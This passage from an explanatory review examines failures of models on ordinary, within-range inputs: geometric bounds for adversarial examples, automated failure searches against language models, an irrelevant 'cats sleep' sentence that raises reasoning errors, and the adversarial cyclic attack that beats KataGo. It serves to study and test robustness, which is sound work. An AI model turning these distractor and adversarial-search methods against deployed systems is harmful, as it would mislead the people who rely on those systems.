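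Both images come from the generator, so both are within range if its outputs define the range. But the bound concerns changes of label, which need not be errors. As with the latent pair search by Jalal and colleagues, the label has to switch somewhere among the in-between objects that a smooth generator produces. A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the paper, called it a significant contribution but objected that classifying every output of a smooth generator may be the wrong task. The reviewer also found the conclusions about the number of dimensions unclear or possibly incorrect. That number doesn't appear in the simple form above. It matters only for judging whether two units is a short distance, and through any effect it has on $L$.

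A generator that never draws an object between a mug and a jug would avoid the objection, but its output would have to jump from mugs to jugs somewhere. $L$ would then be infinite, and the bound would guarantee nothing. The bound is therefore strongest when the generator changes gradually from mugs to jugs, which is also when the correct label is least clear.

### Real images are not spread like spheres

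Gilmer and colleagues showed that their bound doesn't carry over to MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The digits vary a lot in a few directions and hardly at all in most others. Errors placed at the far end of the direction with the most variation can cover 1% of the digits and still be 6.59 units from a digit on average. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had its nearest errors at only 1.3 units, so the geometry of the digits would allow failures to be about five times as far away as they are. A network that Mądry and colleagues trained on worst-case perturbations had a higher error rate, 1.4%, but its nearest errors were about 5.0 units away. The true distance for that network may be somewhat shorter, as better attacks might find closer errors.

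How close the errors are can depend more on their direction than on their number. When the researchers placed the errors along a direction in which digits barely vary, the errors covered only 0.01% of the digits, but the nearest error was on average 0.084 units from a digit. These distances are in pixels and don't account for whether the nearest error looks like a digit, so they describe classic perturbations better than within-range failures.

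For a search that stays within range, the dimension of the data manifold matters, not the number of pixels. The estimates given earlier for photographs of scenes were about 20 and 45 dimensions. On spheres with that many dimensions, an error rate of 1% would allow average distances to the nearest error of about 0.52 and 0.35, compared with 0.10 in 500 dimensions. Natural images don't form a sphere, but these figures suggest that crowding has a much weaker effect within range than pixel counts imply.

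Later work looked for conditions under which a robust classifier can exist. In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) proved that if some classifier withstands changes of a given size, at least one class must occupy an extremely small part of the input space. The data must lie far enough inside the region where the classifier is right that a change of that size can't move them out of it, and in high dimensions almost all of a region's volume is near its edge. Removing the outer 1% of the radius from a ball in 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a small colour picture, leaves about $4\times10^{-14}$ of its volume.

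A robust classifier exists if the classes occupy small regions that are also well separated, because each class can be assigned its own region plus a margin around it. Small volume alone is not enough, since two classes could share the same small region. Pal and colleagues point out that this doesn't contradict the earlier impossibility results, which require data spread out fairly evenly. The result also doesn't show how to find the robust classifier. In the two-boxes example, a cut-off at 15 on any coordinate is robust and perfectly accurate, but the networks still didn't learn one.

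Measurements on real datasets also suggest that geometry is only part of the explanation. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) estimated from samples how strongly data crowd around any sizeable set, and concluded that this crowding is not the only reason existing classifiers are vulnerable. Zhao (2026), reviewing the theory in *From Approximation to Emergence*, also doubts that the sphere argument alone explains practical adversarial examples. He adds that for some learning problems, a robust classifier exists and the data are sufficient to identify it, but a broad family of algorithms cannot find it efficiently.

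In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) tested the assumptions on photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food, and pictures from ten image generators, shrinking each picture to several sizes. They first estimated how much of the space of all pictures each class occupies by fitting a box around its images. For pictures with $n$ pixel values, the box's volume is about $e^{-\lambda n}$, and for seeds $\lambda$ rose from 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 by 96.

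They compared this with a bound by Shafahi and colleagues for data in a cube with sides of length 1. It states that a classifier either gets an input wrong or has a differently labelled point within distance $\epsilon$, with probability at least

$$1-U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon},$$

where $U$ is the highest density that the class reaches anywhere. Data squeezed into a tiny volume must have a huge density. For seeds at 96 by 96 pixels, $U$ would be at least about $e^{80{,}000}$, while for the largest pixel changes the researchers regard as typical, $e^{-\pi\epsilon^2}$ is only about $e^{-9}$. The bound is then far below zero and rules nothing out.

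The estimate of $\lambda$ is probably too high. The researchers had only 300 original photographs of each class of seeds, and they turned these into 30,000 by rotating, cropping and filtering them. Copies of 300 pictures will look thin in a space of 27,648 dimensions however varied real seeds are, and the researchers describe the copies as a numerical device rather than a faithful sample. But even a much smaller $\lambda$ would make the bound useless.

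Their attacks became easier as the pictures got larger, even though the theorem that predicts this does not apply. For the most robust network at each size, the average squared change per pixel value needed to fool it on 90% of pictures fell by a factor of about 6 for food and over 20 for the generated pictures as size increased from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks. (They also misread the sphere result as holding for an optimal classifier, when its bound depends on the error rate.) All of their attacks changed pixels freely, so the results don't show whether failures on ordinary pictures also get closer to correctly handled inputs as resolution rises.

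## What do within-range failures look like in language models and game-playing agents?

Testers search for failures in a language model by changing the words of its prompt. Replacing even one word, such as "more" with "less", may reverse the correct answer, so testers prefer changes whose effect on the answer they know in advance. These include new names and numbers in a fixed template, a paraphrase, or an extra, irrelevant sentence. In a board game, testers vary the opponent's legal moves instead. The best-documented case is KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human, which loses to an opponent that amateurs can beat.

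### Templates, paraphrases and irrelevant sentences

An invented problem might read, "Ana buys 4 mugs at 6 dollars each and pays with a 100-dollar note. How much change does she get?" A tester turns the name, the number of mugs $n$ and the price $p$ into slots. With 20 names, 2 to 8 mugs and whole-dollar prices from 3 to 12, the template produces 1,400 problems, and the correct answer is always $100-np$. The slots and their limits define the range as exactly as the camera intervals did for rendered objects. GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark from 2024, applies this method to school mathematics problems. A model that solves the published version of a problem but fails on many of the variants may have seen the published version in training. The tester also has to keep the arithmetic about equally hard across variants, since seven mugs at 12 dollars take more work than two at 3 dollars.

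Paraphrases cover more of ordinary language, but nobody can compute whether a paraphrase keeps the original meaning. Song, Han and Goodman's survey, *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), separates poor performance from performance that looks adequate but changes under minor variations. The second kind is close to a within-range failure. The survey cites studies in which models' answers changed with the order of the information, the length of the prompt, or a switch between first and third person. Models also gave contradictory moral judgements when the wording of the question changed slightly.

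One of the survey's examples from psychology is a standard test in which a closed box has a misleading label, and the model must predict what a newcomer would expect to find inside. If a tester changes "cardboard box" to "glass box", the correct answer changes because the newcomer can see the contents. Song, Han and Goodman report that newer models such as GPT-4o and o1-mini pass many of the standard tests but remain brittle under simple changes. Before counting an error on a changed question as a within-range failure, a tester has to work out the correct answer to that question.

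Adding an irrelevant sentence avoids most of this difficulty because it leaves the original question intact. Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, searched for short texts that mislead models when added after any mathematics problem. According to The Decoder's *Cat attack on reasoning model shows how important context engineering is*, GPT-4o wrote candidate sentences, DeepSeek V3 served as a cheap model to test them on, and a third model judged the outputs. The researchers then tried the most effective sentences on stronger models such as DeepSeek R1, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

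One of these sentences was "Interesting fact: cats sleep most of their lives." According to the abstract of *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, this sentence more than doubled the chance of a wrong answer. For the search as a whole, the abstract gives an increase of more than 300%, which would mean more than four times as many errors. The body of the paper instead has "more than 300% likely", and The Decoder reports a tripling. These figures are relative and don't give the actual error rates. Errors triple whether they rise from 1% to 3% or from 20% to 60%.

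In such a comparison, the original problem should get as many attempts as the altered one, because a model that samples its answers will sometimes fail without any added sentence. It is also unclear whether the altered problem is within range, since a remark about cats after an algebra problem is much less ordinary than a new buyer in a template. The remark is within range if the model is meant to handle stray text, as a tutor that reads messages from schoolchildren would be, but mathematics problems in the training data may rarely contain anything like it.

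### A tree search over questions

All three methods start from a change that a researcher thought of. *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) instead has a language model write the new questions and uses a tree search to decide which earlier question to build on. It starts from questions in five existing benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, language understanding, programming, everyday situations and common misconceptions. It maintains two trees, one meant for questions on topics unlike those already covered and one for close variants of earlier questions, for example with a different person or property.

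To choose between candidate questions $v$ that descend from the same question $u$, the search picks the one with the highest value of

$$\hat p(v)+\beta\sqrt{\frac{\log N(u)}{N(v)}} .$$

$N$ is the number of tests run from a question or its descendants, and $\hat p(v)$ is the share of those tests that the model failed. The second term is larger for questions that the search has tried less often, and $\beta$ sets its weight. Suppose one question has led to 6 failures in 10 tests and another to 1 failure in 2. With $\beta=1$, their scores are 1.10 and 1.61, so the search returns to the second question, which it has explored less. With $\beta=0.1$, the scores are 0.65 and 0.61, so it continues with the first, which has produced more failures.

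ProbeLLM keeps only questions whose answers it can verify. In the main experiment, GPT-5.2 generates the questions, can search the web and run Python to find or check the answers, and judges whether the tested model's replies match them. This is much better than trusting unsupported answers, but a question with a wrong reference answer will almost always look like a failure. GPT-oss-20b, the most accurate model in the study, failed on about 37% of the generated questions. If 5% of the reference answers were wrong, about one in seven of its apparent failures would be false. Huang and colleagues report that human reviewers confirmed the quality of the questions and the reliability of the judge.

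The twelve tested models, all from 2025 or earlier, included Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o mini and several open-weight models. Error rates ranged from 31% for GPT-oss-20b on questions generated from the language benchmark to 90% for Llama 3.1 8B on programming. Llama 3.1 8B got 71% to 90% of ProbeLLM's questions wrong, compared with 38% to 67% of those from AutoDetect, an earlier automated method. The average cost per generated question was at most ten cents in every setting.

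As with the maps of handwritten digits, these rates don't estimate how often the models fail in use. The main results also combine new topics with close variants. A model that gets a question about an obscure topic in atomic physics wrong may never have learned the topic. A separate error rate for variants of questions the model answered correctly would have been more useful here, because those errors are more like the error on the mug at 43 degrees.

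Huang and colleagues also grouped the failures by how the model went wrong. GPT-5.2 describes each error in words, and another program converts the question and the description into a list of numbers, so that similar failures get similar lists. A clustering method then finds dense groups and leaves out isolated failures. For each group, ProbeLLM gives a language model a few failures from the center and some from the edge, with the edge failures paired with similar questions that the tested model answered correctly. The language model then writes a description of the common weakness. The pairs resemble the frontier pairs that Riccio and Tonella collected, and they help keep the description from overstating the weakness.

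The table compares the groups this method found in failures on the fixed benchmarks with those it found in failures that ProbeLLM uncovered. The last two columns show the number of groups multiplied by their average size.

| Model | Average error rate under ProbeLLM | Groups, fixed benchmarks | Groups, ProbeLLM | Grouped failures, fixed benchmarks | Grouped failures, ProbeLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
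| DeepSeek V3.2 | 42% | 4 | 10 | 121 | 108 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59% | 2 | 11 | 228 | 149 |
| Ministral 14B | 65% | 6 | 18 | 150 | 191 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80% | 4 | 19 | 241 | 239 |

ProbeLLM found 58 groups of failures for these four models, compared with 16 from the benchmarks, and few groups contained failures from both. It had slightly fewer grouped failures, about 690 compared with 740, so its advantage is in variety. Some of that variety comes from the design, because the search is designed to find new topics and the clustering uses the text of the question as well as the error. The same kind of mistake in chemistry and in law could therefore end up in two groups. For the five models with published figures, between 32% and 51% of failures fitted no group.

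### One prompt, many answers

Because a language model's output is partly random, each prompt has some probability of producing a failure. If that probability is 2%, there is about a 90% chance of seeing no failures in five answers and about a 95% chance of seeing at least one in 150.

ProbeLLM records one answer for each question, so some of the failures it finds may be on questions that the model usually gets right. A search that builds on failures will tend to collect these chance errors. Repeating each failed question would separate the questions that the model usually gets right from those it almost always gets wrong.

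Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, measured how many failures a test can miss when it samples only a few answers per prompt. They gave 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety benchmark, to two small models, five times each in one run and 150 times each in a separate run. They counted a response as a failure if an automated judge labeled it unsafe. These failures concern safety rather than ability, since a model that helps with a dangerous request may have done the task well. Sampling only a few answers can miss wrong answers in mathematics in the same way, but the numbers in the table may not apply there.

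| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses, 5 per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Unsafe responses, 150 per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with a failure, 5 responses | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts with a failure, 150 responses | 1,554 | 290 |
| Prompts clean after 5 that failed in the 150 | 790 | 214 |

Five responses per prompt gave more than 28,000 responses in total, which was enough to estimate the overall failure rate but not to tell which prompts could fail. Sampling more responses per prompt doubled the number of prompts found to fail for Qwen and more than tripled it for Gemma.

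The counts of hidden failures are less certain than they appear because a judge's occasional mistakes can also look like rare failures. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe response in a thousand, independently each time, 14% of prompts that drew only safe responses would still show at least one failure in 150 responses. That is close to the 16% of initially clean prompts that later failed for Qwen. For Gemma, only 3.8% later failed, which suggests that false alarms are rarer than one in a thousand, at least on that model's responses. When one of the researchers scored 200 responses without seeing the judge's labels, the researcher and the judge agreed on 80%.

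Broadwater and Broadwater then tried to predict the hidden failures from the first five responses. They trained a set of decision trees on those outcomes, using each prompt's wording and a numerical summary of its meaning. The trees ranked only prompts outside their training data that had produced no failure in five tries. For Qwen, 40.8% of the top tenth failed in the deeper run, and checking that tenth would find about a quarter of all hidden failures, 2.54 times as many as checking a random tenth. For Gemma, it would find 1.87 times as many.

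For Qwen, a much simpler method did nearly as well. Ranking prompts by their similarity to the five most similar known failures gave a gain of 2.40 times. Failures in this benchmark therefore tend to occur among prompts with related content, so a tester who can try only some of the prompts can start with those most like known failures. However, three quarters of Qwen's hidden failures ranked outside the top tenth. The ranking also gives no reliable probability that a particular prompt will fail. Estimating that requires the rare-event methods described earlier.

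### The attack on KataGo

Earlier researchers had found opponents that made simulated robots fail, but those robots performed below human level, so their failures might have come from a general lack of skill. That explanation doesn't apply to KataGo, the strongest Go program with public code, which learned by playing against itself. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Touching stones of one colour form a group, and the opponent captures a group by occupying all the empty points next to it, which are called its *liberties*.

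KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search uses those estimates to look ahead. The number of *visits* measures how much KataGo searches before each move. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) put the threshold for superhuman play at 64 visits in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat KataGo, whose weights stayed frozen. This adversary could place stones or pass, like any player, and it learned from its own moves in repeated games against KataGo. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies instead of assuming that its opponent would play as it did. It began with random weights against an early, weak version of KataGo and moved on to stronger versions with more search as it started winning.

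The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search by getting it to pass too early. That ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules KataGo had trained with. When the researchers barred KataGo from passing until passing could no longer affect the result, this adversary lost all 1,000 games. They then trained another adversary against the protected version.

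The new adversary found a different weakness. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones around a small group of the adversary's stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo's network estimates KataGo's chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. Wang and colleagues call this the cyclic attack. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. When KataGo used ten million visits per move, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games, although with so few games the margin runs from about 58% to 84%. At that setting, a single move can take over an hour on a good home computer.

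Training the adversary took 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary isn't a strong player, since human amateurs beat it. It wins against KataGo by exploiting one specific weakness.

People can also learn the attack. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones. A human professional with that advantage would practically never lose. He also beat Leela Zero, another strong program, at 100,000 visits. Other players have repeated the attack on several more programs. If the adversary had relied on memorised sequences of moves, people would probably have found it much harder to copy.

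### Why a ring of stones causes the error

KataGo's creator, David Wu, suggested in a comment on the forum post *Go has been un-solved* that the network miscounts liberties. A convolutional layer can pass information only between neighbouring points, so each stone in a group might add its own liberties to the count arriving from one side and pass the total on. This works for a chain with branches, but in a ring the count can return to where it started, and the network can count the same liberties again. It might treat a ring with five liberties as if it had ten, which would explain why KataGo leaves the ring undefended.

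Wu tested part of this idea by editing positions. When he broke the ring but left the inner group surrounded, the misjudgement disappeared. Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal activity on two positions that differed by one stone, which closed the ring in only one of them. The activity was similar up to the 25th layer and then differed sharply in a few channels of the 26th. Training on cyclic positions changed the same channels. Both results suggest that the ring itself causes the error, but neither confirms the double counting. Wu said he was more than 70% confident in the general account, which also depends on large rings being too rare for a network to gain much from learning to count them correctly.

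### Defences and the attacks that beat them

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where a cyclic attack was under way, and they later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained it further against the new networks, and it started winning again with a slightly different ring of stones.

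Tseng and colleagues attacked later versions of this defence and tried two of their own. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo to beat the latest adversary and training the adversary to beat the new KataGo. In the other, they replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can pass information directly between distant points on the board. They trained it entirely on games it played against itself and estimated that it reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits. The table gives the visits alongside each win rate because most adversaries win less often when their opponent searches more.

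| Defended program | Adversary | Program's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Original cyclic | 32 | 0% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Cyclic, trained further | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic, trained further | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Last adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
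| Nine rounds of training | New cyclic | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | New cyclic | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic, trained further | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, which does not need a ring, the adversary sets up a position where KataGo gives up two stones for no reason. KataGo then needs to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the capture. KataGo's network receives an input that marks such forbidden moves, so it has the relevant information.

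The nine rounds helped somewhat. The final program beat every earlier adversary in the series, and the new cyclic adversary stopped making progress once its opponent searched more deeply. But training on one kind of ring gave little protection against the next, even though Tseng and colleagues say that the differences between rings are subtle to a human and barely affect how hard the defence is. Over the whole procedure, finding attacks also took about 18 times as much computing as defending against them, which limited how many attacks the program could learn from.

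The transformer result is evidence that the weakness is not specific to convolutional networks. Even the original adversary, trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues suggest that self-play may be the cause, because a program trained only against copies of itself has little incentive to explore unusual positions.

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, provide evidence against that explanation, though they don't discuss it. They trained two networks only on a million games between strong human players. Using positions from 24 of Wang and colleagues' games, they measured an attack probability of 70.44% for a purely convolutional network and 23.91% for one that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. The convolutional network was thus highly vulnerable without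 having played against itself. Large endangered rings are very rare in both human games and self-play games, so the data seem a more likely cause than either the network design or self-play alone.

The mixed network is an improvement, but the test used games from an existing adversary. KataGo's first defence did even better on that kind of test, where the original adversary won none of 50 games, but it failed against a retrained adversary. The 23.91% may therefore be too optimistic an estimate of how the mixed network would do against an adversary trained to beat it.

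### Are the cyclic positions within the range?

These positions are clearly within range under the rules of Go. Both sides reach them by legal moves, and KataGo makes half of those moves itself. Wang and colleagues contrast this with a concurrent study that made KataGo play badly by adding two chosen moves to the board, which gave the network a record of its own play that it would never have produced. The positions are also within range by human judgement, since amateurs can see that the ring is in danger and know how to save it.

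Judged by KataGo's training data, these positions are less clearly within range. Wu guessed that large rings in real danger arise naturally in under 0.1% of games, and noted that a notable case occurs in professional Go only every few years. Such positions are in the support of self-play but far from its typical region. A defender of KataGo can reasonably say that the program had almost no practice with them, a much stronger defence than any available for the engineer's classifier at 43 degrees. Yet they aren't as remote as the corners of the 100-dimensional box, which no realistic amount of sampling would reach. If one game in 10,000 contained a large endangered ring, ten million games would include about a thousand with one.

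The failures are harder to excuse in versions trained after December 2022, because their developers deliberately added cyclic positions to the training data. The May 2024 network, playing at 65,536 visits, still lost 56% of its games to an attack that used a larger ring. If the range were defined narrowly enough to exclude that shape, every new ring would have to be added separately. A human player who understands one ring can deal with the others, and anyone who uses KataGo to analyse games would expect the same of it.

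## Does a within-range failure show a missing ability or an unused one?

The engineer's classifier labels the blue mug correctly at 40 degrees and wrongly at 43. It may never have learned to recognise the mug from that side, or it may have learned enough but fail because of something about the picture or the way she runs it. Researchers try to separate these explanations by keeping the weights frozen and changing something else, such as the object's pose, the number of attempts or the software around the model. In September 2026, a change of software raised one language model's score from 62.7% to 99.9% on a test made of unfamiliar games. People still disagree about whether to credit the model or the software for that result.

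### Three senses of capacity

A claim that a model "can" do something may mean that a network with its architecture could do it given the best possible weights. It may instead mean that the trained weights hold the relevant information, whether or not that information affects the output. Or it may mean that someone can get the model to do it without changing its weights.

Gilmer and colleagues trained a simple network on points from two spheres. The network can classify every point correctly if all 500 of its weights are between 0.59 and 1, but training on a million points didn't produce such weights. They also started the network with weights that made no errors and kept training it. After at most 1,000 more training steps, a search could find errors, even though the average loss on test points kept falling. Training rewards confidence on typical points, and the network gained some of that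 confidence by misclassifying some rare ones.

In a sense, the weights learned from a million points contain a perfect classifier. On typical points, the weights that are too high and too low average out, and since the network gets those points right, the average must lie between 0.59 and 1. Replacing every weight with that average would produce a network that makes no errors. But doing so changes the weights, and a person would think of it only after realising that all directions matter equally.

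A different repair keeps the weights frozen and rotates each point at random before classifying it. Rotation preserves the point's length, and so its correct label, but moves it to a random place on its sphere. The network made no errors on 20 million randomly placed points, so practically every failure that a search finds would disappear. But this repair also relies on knowing that only length matters, which is most of what there is to learn in this task, and the network supplies only the cut-off between the two lengths.

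### Competence, performance and three tests

Psychologists distinguish *competence*, what someone can do, from *performance*, what they do on a particular occasion. According to *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025), Firestone (2020) applied this distinction to comparisons between humans and machines, arguing that a score may not reflect competence because people and machines take the same test under different conditions. Human scores have this problem too. *H-ARC* (2024), which tested paid internet workers on a set of visual puzzles, notes that their average score could change with the pay, the time pressure or the choice of participants. It describes competence as whether any human could solve the problems in principle. This standard is too generous for a model, because a program that keeps guessing will eventually solve any puzzle.

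Three kinds of evidence can suggest that a model has an ability it isn't using, and each needs a control.

- **Success on equivalent neighbours.** The classifier is right at 40 and at 46 degrees, so it probably has what it needs at 43. The neighbours must have the same correct answer and be about equally hard, and there must be enough of them to rule out luck. A classifier that guesses between two labels gets both neighbours right a quarter of the time.
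- **Rescue with frozen weights.** Some procedure turns the wrong answer into the right one without retraining. The procedure must not use the correct label. If the engineer crops the failing picture in ten ways and reports that one crop gave "mug", she has used the label to choose the crop, and a classifier that guessed at random would pass her test 99.9% of the time. She should fix the procedure in advance and also run it on pictures that the classifier got right, to see how many it spoils. Nor may the procedure bring in the ability from outside, for example by asking a better classifier.
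- **A simple readout from internal activations.** The tester trains a formula, usually a weighted sum, to predict the correct label from the numbers inside the network, then applies it to the failures. If it gives the right label, the information had reached that part of the network and later layers failed to use it. She has to train the formula on other pictures and keep it too simple to solve the task alone. The same formula fitted to an untrained network shows how much of its success comes from the fitting.

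A readout can also detect information other than what the model needs. For example, a readout could presumably detect a closed ring from the change that Wang and colleagues found in KataGo's internal activity, but KataGo needs to judge how few liberties the ring has to save it.

### Moving a picture to a familiar pose

Singhal, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception*, rescued classifiers by moving each input to a more familiar pose. Their method, FoCAL, makes several versions of a picture $x$, rates how typical each one looks, and passes the most typical to the frozen classifier $f$:

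$$t^*=\arg\min_{t}\,E\big(t(x)\big),\qquad \hat y=f\big(t^*(x)\big).$$

Here $t$ is a transformation, such as a rotation, and $E$ is a score that is low for typical pictures. One part of $E$ comes from how strongly CLIP matches the picture to the possible labels. The other comes from how well Stable Diffusion separates added noise from the picture. FoCAL uses the list of possible labels but not the picture's correct label.

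The researchers rotated pictures from three standard collections by a random multiple of 45 degrees and measured CLIP's accuracy. Averaging CLIP's outputs over rotated copies, a common method called test-time augmentation, improved accuracy, but less than finding a good pose did.

| Method | CIFAR10 | CIFAR100 | STL10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated picture as it comes | 65.4% | 50.6% | 93.4% |
| Average over rotated copies | 82.8% | 61.7% | 96.6% |
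| Most typical pose (FoCAL) | 93.7% | 76.2% | 97.5% |

Averaging probably does worse because most of the copies are themselves in awkward poses.

For ImageNet, the paper also gives the accuracy on upright pictures and the accuracy when someone supplies the exact angle.

| Classifier | Upright, unaided | Upright, FoCAL | Rotated, unaided | Rotated, FoCAL | Rotated, angle supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
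| ResNet50 | 73.3% | 64.4% | 49.0% | 62.4% | 70.8% |
| ViT | 79.4% | 72.7% | 58.8% | 71.2% | 77.4% |
| CLIP | 77.1% | 75.2% | 67.0% | 73.9% | 75.3% |

Rotation lowers ResNet50's accuracy by 24.3 points, and supplying the angle restores 21.8, so the same weights can recover nearly all of the lost accuracy. FoCAL recovers 13.4 points but lowers accuracy on upright pictures by 8.9, so it would reduce ResNet50's overall accuracy if more than about 60% of the pictures were upright. Singhal and colleagues suggest using it only when necessary, and in a preliminary test they could tell upright pictures from others 95% of the time.

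In this experiment, other models turn the images upright for ResNet50. Stable Diffusion alone picked the right rotation 82.7% of the time, CLIP alone 68.9%, and the two together 89.5%. The experiment therefore shows that ResNet50 can recognise many objects once another model has turned them upright, which is a weaker claim than saying it can recognise them sideways. The case that CLIP has this ability is stronger, because a CLIP model supplies part of the score used to choose the rotation.

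Singhal and colleagues describe their sideways pictures as outside the training distribution, because people mostly photograph things upright. The method is less useful to the engineer, whose turntable makes every angle equally common.

### A rescue that almost any change achieves

The same researchers tried to correct errors caused by viewpoint. They chose video frames of real objects for which a version of CLIP had given the correct label a probability below 0.3. A program called TRELLIS built a three-dimensional model from each frame and drew it from other directions, and FoCAL picked the most typical view. Accuracy rose from 5.7% to 49.5%.

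Two control conditions make this less impressive. Always using the same TRELLIS view, with no ranking, gave 45.9%. Rotating the flat picture by a random angle gave 38.8%, three quarters of the whole gain. A random tilt should normally make an object harder to recognise. Singhal and colleagues found the result surprising and suggested that frames picked for their difficulty may sit at extreme points, so that moving away in almost any direction helps. The result is what one would expect if failures are scattered among successes. The selection also partly explains it, because results on a set of near-certain failures can improve a lot but can hardly get worse.

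The classifier was right 12.0% of the time on rendered objects seen from their worst viewpoint. Accuracy rose to 56.2% with one random TRELLIS view, 61.6% with FoCAL's single best view, and 71.3% with an average over FoCAL's ten best views.

All of these except the random tilt depend on TRELLIS to generate sides of the object that the original picture doesn't show. If the engineer's picture showed only the bottom of a mug, TRELLIS would have to generate a handle, and the classifier might then answer "mug" correctly because of a handle that wasn't in the original picture.

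### When does voting help?

The engineer could avoid a generator by taking nine photographs at slightly different angles and using the majority label. Suppose 80% of nearby views are right and the errors are independent. The majority is right when at least five of the nine are, so the probability is

$$\sum_{k=5}^{9}\binom{9}{k}\,0.8^{k}\,0.2^{\,9-k}=0.066+0.176+0.302+0.302+0.134=0.98 .$$

If the model were right on only 40% of nearby views, a majority vote over nine of them would be right 27% of the time, so voting would lower accuracy.

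Whether the errors are independent matters more than the number of votes. If the failures near a picture form one connected patch and all nine photographs fall inside it, all nine are wrong, and so is their vote. If a fifth of the engineer's pictures lie deep in such patches and the rest have only correct neighbours, a single photograph is still right 80% of the time, but voting does not improve on that.

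How far apart she takes the photographs also matters. In the earlier example, the failures occupied sixty separate ranges, each 0.03 degrees wide. If she spreads nine shots at random over three degrees either side of a failure, each shot has a 0.5% chance of being wrong, and the majority vote will almost never be wrong. If the same failures instead formed one block 1.8 degrees wide and she started from its centre, about 30% of the shots would be wrong, and the vote would fail about one time in ten. If she then spread the shots over only half a degree either side, all of them would be wrong.

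The same arithmetic applies when a language model answers one question several times. Voting removes an error that appears in 2% of the answers but keeps one that appears in 80%. Using the answer key to pick the best answer breaks the rule against using the label.

### More reasoning and more memory

Language models can also reason for longer before they answer. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests this on small turn-based games that come without instructions. Ordinary people can solve all of them. The games are meant to be unfamiliar, so they are within range only if the task, not the training data, defines the range.

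For each completed level, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) divides the number of actions in a human baseline by the number the model took, caps the ratio at 1.15 and squares it. A model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level. A model that completed every level with 26% more actions than the baseline would win every game but score about 63%.

A *harness* is the software that passes observations to a model, stores information to show the model again later, and carries out its actions. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for one model on two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only whatever notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests, and it shortens long conversations by *compaction*, which replaces older material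 with a summary.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The widely quoted figures of 62.7% and 99.9% come from different effort levels. When the levels match, the gap ranges from 36 percentage points at maximum effort to about 80 at low effort.

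On the Standard harness, raising reasoning effort from medium to maximum adds 24 points with the same weights. Yet the model does worse at low effort than with no reasoning. One possible reason is that the model's whole reply carries over to the next turn, according to the prompt printed in *ARC-AGI-3*. With reasoning off, any working has to go in the reply, so it is kept. At low effort, some of it may go into hidden reasoning that the harness then discards.

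Extra thinking doesn't rescue every failure. KataGo went on losing most of its games to the original cyclic attack even at its deepest search.

### Does the model or the harness earn the difference?

OpenAI had already defended its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in July 2026, after it scored 7.8%. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed much of the low score to how the official harness handled memory. The harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and switched on compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI trains and sells its models with reasoning retained, so on this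 view the official harness was an unusual handicap.

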